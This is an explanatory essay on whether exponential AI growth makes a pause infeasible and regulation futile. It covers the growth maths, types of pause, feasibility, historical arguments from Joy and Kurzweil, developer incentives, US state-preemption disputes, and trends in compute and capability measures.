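# Exponential technology growth as a premise for AI policy: when a pause is and is not feasible

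## What does it mean to say that an exponential technology cannot be paused?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly for more than a decade, and people disagree about whether anyone could deliberately halt that improvement. One answer, the inevitability claim, is that no one's decision can pause a technology that grows exponentially. Some writers and officials go further and conclude that regulating AI is futile or harmful. The question became more urgent in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown. The heads of several rival companies publicly backed him, and US President Donald Trump rejected the idea. The words "exponential", "pause" and "cannot" in the inevitability claim each have more than one meaning.

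### Exponential growth and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same factor in every equal period of time. The doubling time, d, is the time it takes to double. If the quantity starts at x0, its size after a time t is

x(t) = x0 · 2^(t/d)

After one doubling time the quantity is twice its starting size, and after three it is eight times. The yearly growth factor is 2^(12/d), where d is the doubling time in months. A doubling time of four months gives 2^3, or 8x a year, and one of seven months gives 2^(12/7), or about 3.3x a year. Over three years the first quantity grows 512-fold and the second about 35-fold, so a difference of a few months in doubling time greatly changes the projected growth.

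A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, so it appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale. Exponential growth can be slow. Savings at 2 per cent interest grow exponentially and take about 35 years to double. If the doubling time shrinks, growth is faster than exponential, though in everyday speech people use the same word for both.

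In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, the transcript of a 2017 Council on Foreign Relations interview, the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the Human Genome Project to show how easily people misjudge exponential growth. Seven years in, researchers had collected 1 per cent of the genome, and critics projected that the project would take 700 years in total. Kurzweil pointed out that the amount collected had been doubling every year and that 1 per cent is a little under seven doublings from 100. By his account, the project finished seven years later. He had also plotted how many calculations per second a dollar buys, starting with the 1890 census, and found a curve so smooth that neither the world wars nor the Great Depression was visible on it. People who hold the inevitability claim can take this as its core intuition, that a law is unlikely to bend the curve if events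 of that size did not.

Real quantities usually meet a limit. Bacteria in a flask double until food runs short, after which growth slows and stops. The standard description of this pattern is the logistic curve, or S-curve, which adds a ceiling K to the formula:

x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x0 − 1) · 2^(−t/d))

While x is far below K, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the 1 beside it. Dropping the 1 gives almost exactly x0 · 2^(t/d), the exponential formula. The table compares the two curves for a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year at first, with a ceiling of 1,000 for the S-curve.

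| Year | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 891 |

For the first five years the curves differ by about 3 per cent or less, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. An observer therefore cannot tell from early data alone whether a ceiling exists or how high it is. The inevitability claim is about whether people can decide to pause, which is a separate question from whether growth will level off because something runs out.

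### Training, inference and the frontier

An AI model is a computer program that learns from data. It learns during training, when developers' software repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Inference is running the model to produce outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of the evidence on AI risk, defines inference-time scaling as giving a model more computing power while it runs so that it can solve harder problems. Some gains in capability therefore come without a new training run.

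The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of floating point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, that computers perform during training. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, the largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP set in a rule, which then applies to every model trained with more.

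An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Anyone with a copy can run it or train it further without the developer's help, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed definition and describes three approaches: comparing a model with today's best, asking whether it could have dangerous capabilities, and counting training compute. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the term by capability, sets no fixed threshold, and lets the boundary move as the technology and its uses change. The definition affects which models a pause would cover. If a rule compares models with the current best, it covers different models each year. A fixed compute threshold avoids this but may miss a capable model that needed less compute.

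### Kinds of pause

A pause is a deliberate, temporary stop to a specified kind of AI work. In 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate about pausing AI. Nearly all the participants thought AI was dangerous, but *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that they could not agree on what "pause" meant. One of them, David Manheim, concluded afterwards that many opponents of a pause were arguing against something its supporters had never proposed.

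Part of the confusion is that a pause could mean halting training, release, chip production or research. A halt to training prevents new models above some size but leaves existing ones in use. A halt to release withholds new models from the public while developers keep building and using them in-house. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing and responsible scaling, cites limiting deployment but not training as an example of totally misaimed regulation. A halt to chip production would eventually limit both training and inference, though chips already in data centres would keep working. A halt to research would restrict work on the methods themselves, whereas *Pause For Thought* expects a ban on large training runs to only very slightly slow algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given capability.

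Pauses also differ in who stops. A company can halt its own work, and a country can require the companies on its territory to stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a short domestic pause in the United States would cover most frontier development. A pause by all countries needs an agreement and some way to check compliance. Existing law already contains powers to stop AI, though mostly on a smaller scale in the examples here. *The Law of Stop* (2026) records who may order a halt, and what the halt applies to, in forty legal instruments. The stop button in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to an AI system. A California statute requires a provider to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has removed the required disclosure of AI origin. Utah's AI Policy Act has no stop provision.

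Proposed pauses range from six months to centuries. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* discusses both a short domestic pause and a global moratorium that would last until safety problems were solved. The moratorium would still allow some work, such as narrow AI systems for biology and medicine, and would allow more as understanding improved.

A pause may also be conditional, with the parties committing to stop if a stated danger appears or a stated safeguard is missing. Conditions can also govern when a pause ends. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a ban until 2050 on research that risks creating conscious machines. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) points out that the proposal leaves open when the ban should begin, what exactly it should cover, and which discoveries would justify lifting it early or extending it.

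The positions in the 2023 debate combine these choices differently:

| Position | Who stops | How long | What the timing depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | AI companies, on request | Six months, perhaps more | Nothing; it starts at once |
| Surgical pause | The leading developer, ideally others too | Less than the lead over the nearest rival | Dangerous AI being close |
| Regulatory pause | States that set up a regulator, with pressure on the rest | Until the regulator is at work | Rules and institutions being ready |
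| Total stop | Every state, under coercion if need be | Possibly decades | No set end |

The fifth position was not to pause. The surgical version ties the length of a pause closely to the leader's advantage over its rivals. If the leader is two years ahead, supporters of a surgical pause would have it pause for just under two years, though they admit that nobody may know the size of the lead or how near the danger is.

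A slowdown, which Amodei calls pacing, reduces speed without a full stop. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* quotes his aim as giving risk prevention "time to keep up". In the growth formula, a slowdown makes d longer, while a complete pause holds x flat for a while. If a quantity that doubles every four months stands still for six months and then resumes its old pace, it will remain six months behind, or about 2.8 times smaller than it would otherwise have been. This assumes that the pause creates no overhang, which is a buildup of unused chips or methods that allows a jump when the pause ends.

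### Four senses of "feasible"

*Political Feasibility*, by Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, roughly defines a state of affairs as feasible if we could actually bring it about. Most of the difficulty is in defining "could". In *The feasibility issue*, Nicholas Southwood distinguishes what an agent could do from what it will do. Australia will almost certainly not invade Tuvalu, but it could. He discusses a test that he and Geoffrey Brennan proposed in 2007, under which something is feasible for an agent who would be reasonably likely to succeed if they tried. By that test, Australia can process refugees on its own soil, although its government has no wish to try, but it cannot eradicate recreational drug use however hard it tries. Similarly, a forecast that no government will order an AI pause does not show that none could.

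The test has a known weakness that helps the inevitability claim. Southwood imagines a champion swimmer who would save a drowning person if he tried, but whose pathological fear of jellyfish makes him incapable of trying. Many people would deny that the rescue is feasible for him. A defender of the inevitability claim could say that rivalry likewise makes states incapable of trying to pause. Southwood adds that a group may be unable to act together even if every member is able to do its part. However, he does not accept that an option is infeasible just because it requires great sacrifice, since the alternatives may require more.

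For an AI pause, "feasible" covers at least four questions, and a proposal can pass on one and fail on another.

A pause is enforceable if the authorities imposing it can detect and stop violations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sketches one way to do this, a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above an agreed threshold by combining technical containment, systems for tracing computing power, and regulatory authority.

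A pause is politically attainable if the people with the power to adopt it would do so. The same paper identifies the missing piece as the collective will to build its button. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report, notes that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked. The Deccan Chronicle's *Is It Possible To Slow Down Development of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) lists the obstacles as competition, US government reluctance and geopolitics, which mainly affect political attainability. Attainability also depends on which restriction is proposed. According to the Associated Press, Amodei thinks rival states could most easily agree to ban narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thinks agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing to a speed limit on AI that improves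 itself harder still.

A pause is sustainable if, once begun, it would hold for as long as intended. *Pause For Thought* describes the worry that better methods and cheaper chips would in time let people train advanced models on laptops, beyond any regulator's practical reach. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett raises the opposite worry, that there is a considerable chance society would slide into a ban with no end.

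Effectiveness concerns whether a pause would achieve its purpose, which is normally to reduce danger. This is separate from the other questions about a pause, as the six-month pause debated in 2023 illustrates. According to *Pause For Thought*, most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next large training run anyway, so every company could have fully complied without losing anything.

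### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the case against regulation runs as follows:

1. AI grows exponentially.
2. No one can pause a technology that grows exponentially.
3. So no one can pause AI.
4. No one should regulate what no one can pause.
5. So no one should regulate AI.

The argument works only if each term keeps the same meaning throughout. It fails if "AI" means the price of computing in step 1 and the training of frontier models in step 3, or if "can" shifts from enforceability to political attainability. A person can also accept only part of the argument. Kurzweil believed in the smooth curve and opposed slowing AI down, but he wanted ethical guidelines for it and spoke approvingly of their becoming law.

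Step 1 can be tested by measuring what in AI is growing exponentially and identifying what sustains that growth. Step 2 is a generalisation about technology, so it can be tested against the history of other fast-growing technologies and of attempts to pause AI. Step 3 can be examined directly by asking what a pause of frontier AI would have to control, whether continued growth would weaken the pause, and whether rival states could maintain it. Step 4 depends on whether regulation can still be useful without a pause, and on whether people can build safeguards and rules while development continues.

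## How is the claim used against regulation, and does the conclusion follow?

### Joy and Kurzweil in 2000

People made the inevitability claim well before today's AI systems existed. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in Wired magazine that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter atom by atom) and robotics could each produce things that copy themselves, so one accident or attack might spread out of control. Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous of this work by no longer pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent. He expected checking compliance across commercial industries to be difficult but possible.

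Joy was confident that computing would keep growing quickly. He expected computers to match the processing power of the human brain by about 2030, and he gave that as a reason to stop in time.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, shared Joy's fear of self-replicating technology and usually defended Joy's forecasts against sceptics. He thought technology had always grown at least exponentially, which he called the law of accelerating returns. But he rejected the proposal to give up whole fields. Nanotechnology, he wrote, was the inevitable result of a trend towards smaller components throughout engineering, and many separate projects were pursuing it for different purposes, so there was no central effort to shut down. The benefits and dangers came from the same research, since a field that could produce a new pathogen could also produce insulin and cancer treatments. Stopping would be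 "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". If governments banned a broad field, the work would continue underground, and the least responsible people would end up with all the expertise.

Kurzweil nevertheless accepted considerable regulation. He supported what he called fine-grained relinquishment, which would prohibit particular uses of a technology. One example was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that engineers not build machines able to replicate in the natural environment. Another was a ban on self-replicating machines that carry their own instructions. In a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, the machines would instead fetch their instructions from a secure central server, whose operators could prevent unwanted copying. Kurzweil also wanted oversight by regulatory bodies and computer-assisted surveillance by the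 police. By his own account, he and Joy differed over how narrowly to draw the prohibitions.

Only one of Kurzweil's reasons, the trend in miniaturisation, has much to do with a growth curve. The others concern benefits, profits and enforcement, and they help explain why he could accept narrow bans. A company that agrees not to build free-living replicators can still sell almost everything else it makes, so it would gain much less by breaking that rule than by breaking a ban on all nanotechnology.

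His example of a successful defence, the one against computer viruses, was weaker. He estimated that viruses did less than 0.1 per cent as much damage as computers did good, and he expected people to respond more intensely to a lethal threat. But antivirus software improves after each outbreak, and people may get no chance to learn from a first outbreak that kills on a large scale.

MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000) made a different objection to Joy, calling it arrogant to think that human logic could predict the effects of human actions. That doubt applies equally to confident forecasts that a technology must arrive.

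### Later arguments against stopping AI

In 2023 an open letter asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months. Kurzweil did not sign it and explained why in a public statement. He called the letter's criterion too vague to be practical and warned that those who paused might fall far behind companies or countries that refused. He thought more tailored measures could address the signatories' safety concerns without delaying research in fields such as medicine and energy.

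Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed the letter on other grounds. He and two co-authors argued that many AI applications would take years to reach wide use, and that governments could handle most problems with existing laws, including civil rights and consumer protection statutes, powers to recall defective products and rules for particular industries. They thought new rules should respond to actual problems rather than predicted ones. Thierer also praised a Bloomberg editorial whose writers thought that six months would do little to halt AI but that a pause would probably grow into general opposition to progress.

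Thierer's case does not depend on the inevitability claim. If a pause could lead to stagnation, then people can stop AI. A pause can be both futile and harmful only if it is futile in one place and harmful in another. It might fail to slow AI worldwide while setting back the country that adopts it.

Many later opponents argue this way. Free Beacon's August 2026 essay *The Perils of Pausing AI* compares the proposals of two left-wing members of Congress to unilateral disarmament. It points out that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and that hackers have already used an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites. It also credits American promises of protection with keeping most US allies from building a bomb. This last point counts against inevitability, since it means some countries chose to go without a powerful weapon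 when they had good enough reasons.

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith thinks that people could slow AI down if they were frightened enough, but could never halt it completely. He reckons that halving the speed of progress would only postpone an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. He also doubts that researchers could use the extra years to make the explosion safe. He therefore objects to a slowdown more on grounds of effectiveness than feasibility.

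President Trump's stated reasons for refusing to slow AI in September 2026 have little to do with exponential growth either. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he wanted to keep America's lead over China ("Whoever wins AI, wins") and called the companies' warnings a hoax. In NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*, he claims that the government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies. *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) reports that he acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no specifics.

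Trump's worry that China would benefit if the United States slowed down assumes that the United States could slow down. In June 2026 his administration had banned two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks. It used export control law because, according to The Straits Times, there were no safety laws specific to AI. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told Amodei that a company frightened by its own unreleased models did not need permission to slow down. Sacks suspected the leading companies of seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals.

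None of these people defends the whole argument from exponential growth to no regulation. Kurzweil and Smith come closest to claiming that nobody can stop AI, yet Kurzweil wants oversight and Smith thinks a slowdown is possible. Thierer and Trump are more hostile to new rules, but they argue from cost, competition and doubts about the danger.

### Many developers with strong incentives

The best case for the inevitability claim treats growth as a result of competition. Smith quotes the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that every advance in automation brings a compelling economic, military or even artistic advantage. Vinge concluded that a law against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". On this view, AI improves steadily because many developers have strong reasons to improve it. If one stops, the others take its customers and staff, and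 overall progress barely changes. If no single developer matters much, progress should follow a smooth curve.

In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) describes how this pressure works inside the industry. Each week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. Every company might therefore agree that a slowdown would make AI safer, but none wants to go first. She adds that OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

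Whether a pause holds depends on the number of developers as well as their motives. Suppose each developer has a 95 per cent chance of keeping to a pause for a year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them comply is about 86 per cent with three developers (0.95^3), about 60 per cent with ten, and about 8 per cent with fifty.

The growth rate does not appear directly in this calculation, but it can affect the 95 per cent. Faster progress in AI may lower that figure by giving developers more to gain from cheating, while inspections and penalties can raise it again. Defending this version of the claim requires evidence of how many developers could train a frontier model and what each would gain or lose by stopping, which a growth curve alone does not provide.

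### What a growth curve can show

A curve describes growth but does not cause it. *Shells and peripherals* quotes the historian Leo Marx's more general point, from a 2010 essay, that "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen." AI improves because people buy chips, write software and pay for electricity, so anyone who extends the curve is predicting that they will keep doing so. Nobody tried to stop all the leading developers at once during the years the data cover, so the data cannot show what would happen if somebody did.

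People who share Kurzweil's view can reply that wars and the Depression did not change his curve, which is good evidence that progress in computing can survive large shocks. But none of those events was an attempt to stop computing, and during the Second World War governments paid for some of the first electronic computers.

They can also reply that AI is beginning to cause its own growth. Smith cites a guess by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If that is right, AI's current capabilities partly determine how fast it improves. The work still depends on computers that people own and can switch off, but faster improvement would leave them less time to decide whether to do so.

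### Technological determinism and the completion conjecture

Some defenders of inevitability appeal to technological determinism, a label that covers two ideas. One is that technology shapes society. The other is that technology develops along a course people cannot change.

*Water Above the Ocean*, by a self-described technodeterminist, argues that technology shapes society. Rice, for example, needs irrigation that somebody has to fund and control, so a society that grows it has to organise itself accordingly. This can be true even if people are free to decide whether to grow rice, so the argument does not support the inevitability claim that people cannot stop a technology from developing.

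Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, went further in its essay *The future of AI is already written*. It compared humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, and argued that technologies emerge spontaneously once the necessary conditions exist and that attempts to steer them can only delay the inevitable.

Simultaneous inventions give the theory some support. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876, so the telephone would probably have arrived without Bell. But such cases only show that an invention rarely depends on one inventor, not what would happen if a government removed one of the necessary conditions. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago rejects total determinism and argues that people can practise differential technology development, which means advancing protective technologies ahead of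 dangerous ones.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a more careful thesis, the technological completion conjecture. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* describes it as the view that people will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, as long as scientific and technological development efforts continue. The conjecture sets no date, so it is compatible with a pause of five years or fifty. It also allows technologies to arrive in many different orders, including one in which safeguards come first.

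The proviso can be read in two ways. If "efforts" means work on a particular capability, the conjecture doesn't cover a permanent ban on that work. If "efforts" means science as a whole, the conjecture implies that AI would eventually arrive despite a ban. That is a much stronger claim, and it needs separate evidence that no ban could last.

A defender can answer that the proviso makes no practical difference because rivals will never all stop. This may be true, but it repeats the argument from incentives, and the conjecture adds nothing to that argument. In Smith's version of the reply, a few extra years are worth little if an intelligence explosion will come anyway. Their value depends on whether people can use them to reduce the danger.

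### From "cannot be paused" to "should not be regulated"

Even if nobody could pause AI, it would not follow that nobody should regulate it. Nobody can stop earthquakes, but many countries have building codes to limit the damage they cause. Governments also regulated electricity and cars while both were spreading. Britain's Motor Car Act of 1903 required drivers to hold licences and owners to register their vehicles when very few people had a car. Cars continued to spread after the law took effect, but it affected how people drove them.

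Milinda Moragoda, a former Sri Lankan cabinet minister, uses the difficulty of stopping AI as an argument for regulation. In a 2026 opinion article for NDTV, he doubts that the world can realistically slow AI down while the United States and China compete. He concludes that governments should build guardrails around a technology that will continue to develop. He points out that societies developed regulations and institutions to absorb the effects of electricity and aviation rather than abandon either technology.

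Opponents of regulation can reply that AI changes much faster than cars did, so a rule may be out of date before it takes effect. This is a serious problem for detailed technical rules, but less of one for a general duty such as reporting accidents. They can also reply that domestic rules help foreign competitors, which is most plausible for rules that make AI more expensive to develop. Rules about how people use AI within a country can apply equally to foreign and domestic products.

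*White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a Texas law that requires government agencies and health care providers to disclose when they use AI to deal with the public, and prohibits the development of AI that encourages suicide or crime. Neither provision depends on anyone's ability to pause AI.

### How belief in inevitability can fulfil itself

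A developer that expects its rivals to continue regardless has little reason to hold back, and by continuing it gives them the same reason to continue. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), describes a feeling of "inevitability and helplessness" among people who create AI. She says some of them want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, urged the industry to rethink its assumption that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in almost every field, is inevitable.

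The effect of such beliefs depends on what a developer would gain by continuing alone. The table gives invented payoffs for one of two developers, and higher numbers are better for that developer.

| Developer's choice | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Continue, if a lead is very profitable | 4 | 1 |
| Continue, if a lead is profitable but dangerous | 2 | 1 |

If continuing alone is worth 4, the developer does better by continuing whatever its rival does, so its beliefs about the rival make no difference. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If continuing alone is worth only 2, the developer's best choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. Let p be the probability it assigns to the rival pausing. Pausing is then worth 3p on average, while continuing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so the developer should pause if p is greater than one half. A widespread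 belief that nobody will stop lowers p, which can by itself cause a race that both developers would have preferred to avoid.

Defenders of the inevitability claim can reply that their pessimism is accurate because AI companies really are in a prisoner's dilemma. Rival executives' support for Amodei's proposal is some evidence against this, but executives risk little by endorsing a slowdown that may never happen. A government can also change a prisoner's dilemma by imposing penalties. In the table, a penalty greater than 1 for continuing alone would reduce the payoff from 4 to less than 3, so a developer that expected its rival to pause would prefer to pause too.

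### Fast growth as a reason to act sooner

Kurzweil and former US vice-president Al Gore both spoke at HumanX, a 2026 AI conference in San Francisco. They agreed that AI was improving exponentially but drew opposite conclusions. According to the magazine Worth, Kurzweil showed his chart of computing power per dollar and predicted that AI's positive effects would overcome the negative ones. The magazine's reporter summarised his position as "You cannot vote against an exponential", but the article does not attribute the phrase to Kurzweil.

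Gore compared AI with the globalisation of the 1990s, when he said the mistake was leaving people unprepared for the consequences. He expected AI to eliminate many office jobs and was amazed at how little governments were doing about it. He did not want to stop AI, and his investment firm holds stakes in about thirty AI-related companies.

Some politicians also treat fast growth as a deadline. After Wang's warning, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause on advanced AI and said action could not wait until 2027, Common Dreams reports. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, are more cautious. They are uncertain how close companies are to automating AI research, but want the government to take "low-regret" steps now, which would have little downside if the risks turn out to be overblown.

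Fast growth makes delay more harmful, but it also makes an early rule more likely to fit badly later. In three years the technology may be very different, whether a legislature has waited or has passed a rigid law that it cannot easily amend. The growth rate alone does not show which mistake would do more harm.

### The dispute over state AI laws

In the United States, the fight over AI regulation has largely been about which level of government should make the rules. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas proposed in a budget bill that states refrain from enforcing AI laws for ten years or lose federal funding. Alan Butler heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns against such measures. In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025), he objected that that year's proposals would have blocked the states entirely, whereas earlier talks on privacy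 law had aimed to create a federal standard.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican like Cruz, led the opposition with an amendment. The Senate rejected the ten-year proposal by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). That September, Cruz said his idea was "not at all dead".

The administration then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds, as Broadband Breakfast reports in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). By May 2026 the Commerce Department's review of state laws had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In July the Federal Trade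 Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act, which the state had already replaced with a weaker law.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that it considered too burdensome. States "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the framework quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). They would keep general laws that protect children and consumers, and local control over where data centres are built. Sacks argued that fifty different sets of rules threatened innovation and America's lead in AI. This argument assumes that state laws can affect how fast companies develop AI, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that regulation is futile.

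Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would limit the states while giving the federal government new powers. For three years, states could not regulate how companies build AI. In return, companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months. Each violation could cost them up to $1 million a day.

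A later bill by the same two members, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that in November 2026 Trahan proposed keeping state laws in force where they are more protective than the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats had by then won majorities in both chambers, so a new Congress will take up the question in January 2027.

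*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December debate in which both sides wanted more oversight of AI. Matt Schruers, head of a technology industry association, wanted one national standard because conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small companies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and objected that a three-year limit on state laws could prevent states from responding to new risks.

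## What is growing exponentially in AI, and what keeps it growing?

Whether three years is a lifetime in AI, as Fiefia put it, depends on what one measures. If recent rates continued for three years, the compute used in the largest training runs would grow about 100-fold, while the biggest technology companies' yearly capital spending would grow five- to sixfold. A claim that AI grows exponentially therefore has to specify the quantity. Money, chips and electricity are inputs. Algorithmic progress is improvement in how well developers use them, and tests of finished models measure what the models can do.

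### Spending, chips, power and training compute

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77 per cent from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). At that rate, the total would pass the annual output of the US economy, about $30 trillion, in under seven years. Growth in spending will therefore have to slow before long, whether or not anyone pauses AI.

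The stock of AI chips has grown faster than that. It has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3x a year, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by four economists in World Commerce Review. The largest training runs have grown faster still, at 4x to 5x a year since 2010, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which warns that data on models since 2024 are scarce. If both rates held, the share of the world's AI chips used by the largest run would rise by 20 to 50 per cent each year, which cannot go on indefinitely either.

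All these chips need electricity. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, put the power capacity of the largest operating AI data centre at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*).

People keep supplying these inputs because they expect to profit. Bergeaud and Rivaton argue in *El silicio, y no el software, decidirá la carrera de la IA* that ChatGPT created the market that now pays for the hardware on which developers will train its successors. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that outside investors still finance most of their spending. Those investors are betting on future models, so they would have less reason to pay for more chips if they came to expect a long pause.

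### Algorithmic progress

Developers have also learned to do more with each chip, and Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of how quickly. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Estimates for the whole development process range from 3.5x to 10x a year. Gundlach and colleagues found smaller pretraining gains, 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at frontier scale, which suggests that many new methods help mainly when developers have a lot of compute.

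A simpler check is the training time needed to match a fixed target, such as GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year.

METR has estimated how much work such gains take by studying the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements made the training 33 times faster, and that each 1 per cent gain took roughly 16 hours of human work, mostly on ideas that failed. A 33-fold gain equals about 350 compounded gains of 1 per cent, so the whole improvement would have taken something like 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of one person's full-time work. METR stresses that its estimate is very uncertain, but smooth algorithmic progress clearly takes a great deal of labour.

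### Time horizons and capability scores

METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4, from March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes. METR's later *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are too short.

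The time horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but the doubling time depends on the years and success rate chosen. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured the time horizon as the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
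| METR, 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6x |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 17x |
| UK AI Security Institute, 80 per cent success | 4.2 months | 7.2x |

The choice of doubling time matters a great deal in a forecast. Over three years, a 12-hour horizon grows to about 580 hours (14 working weeks) if it doubles every 196 days, and to about 61,000 hours (30 working years) if it doubles every 89 days. The 89-day figure is based on the shortest period of data, and METR later corrected an error that had inflated the results of recent models, cutting some by 20 per cent.

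The best score on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, has grown linearly since 2024, rising by a roughly constant number of points a year. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score rose by about 9 points a year over the first 21 months and 14 points a year over the next 21.

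The same record becomes exponential in different units. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e raised to the power of the index score, which suits their equations. A gain of 14 points a year then multiplies capability by about 1.2 million, though nobody thinks AI became that much more useful. The index ranks models and spaces them consistently, but it has no natural unit, so we can't use it to tell whether capability itself grows exponentially. The claim of exponential growth is best supported for money, chips and FLOP, which do have natural units.

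### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is meant to explain why exponential growth continues. People use each generation of technology to build the next, so progress speeds up. Any one technology follows an S-curve and eventually reaches its limits, but by then another is ready to replace it. Computing moved from relays to vacuum tubes and then to integrated circuits, and Kurzweil holds that these S-curves add up to one long exponential.

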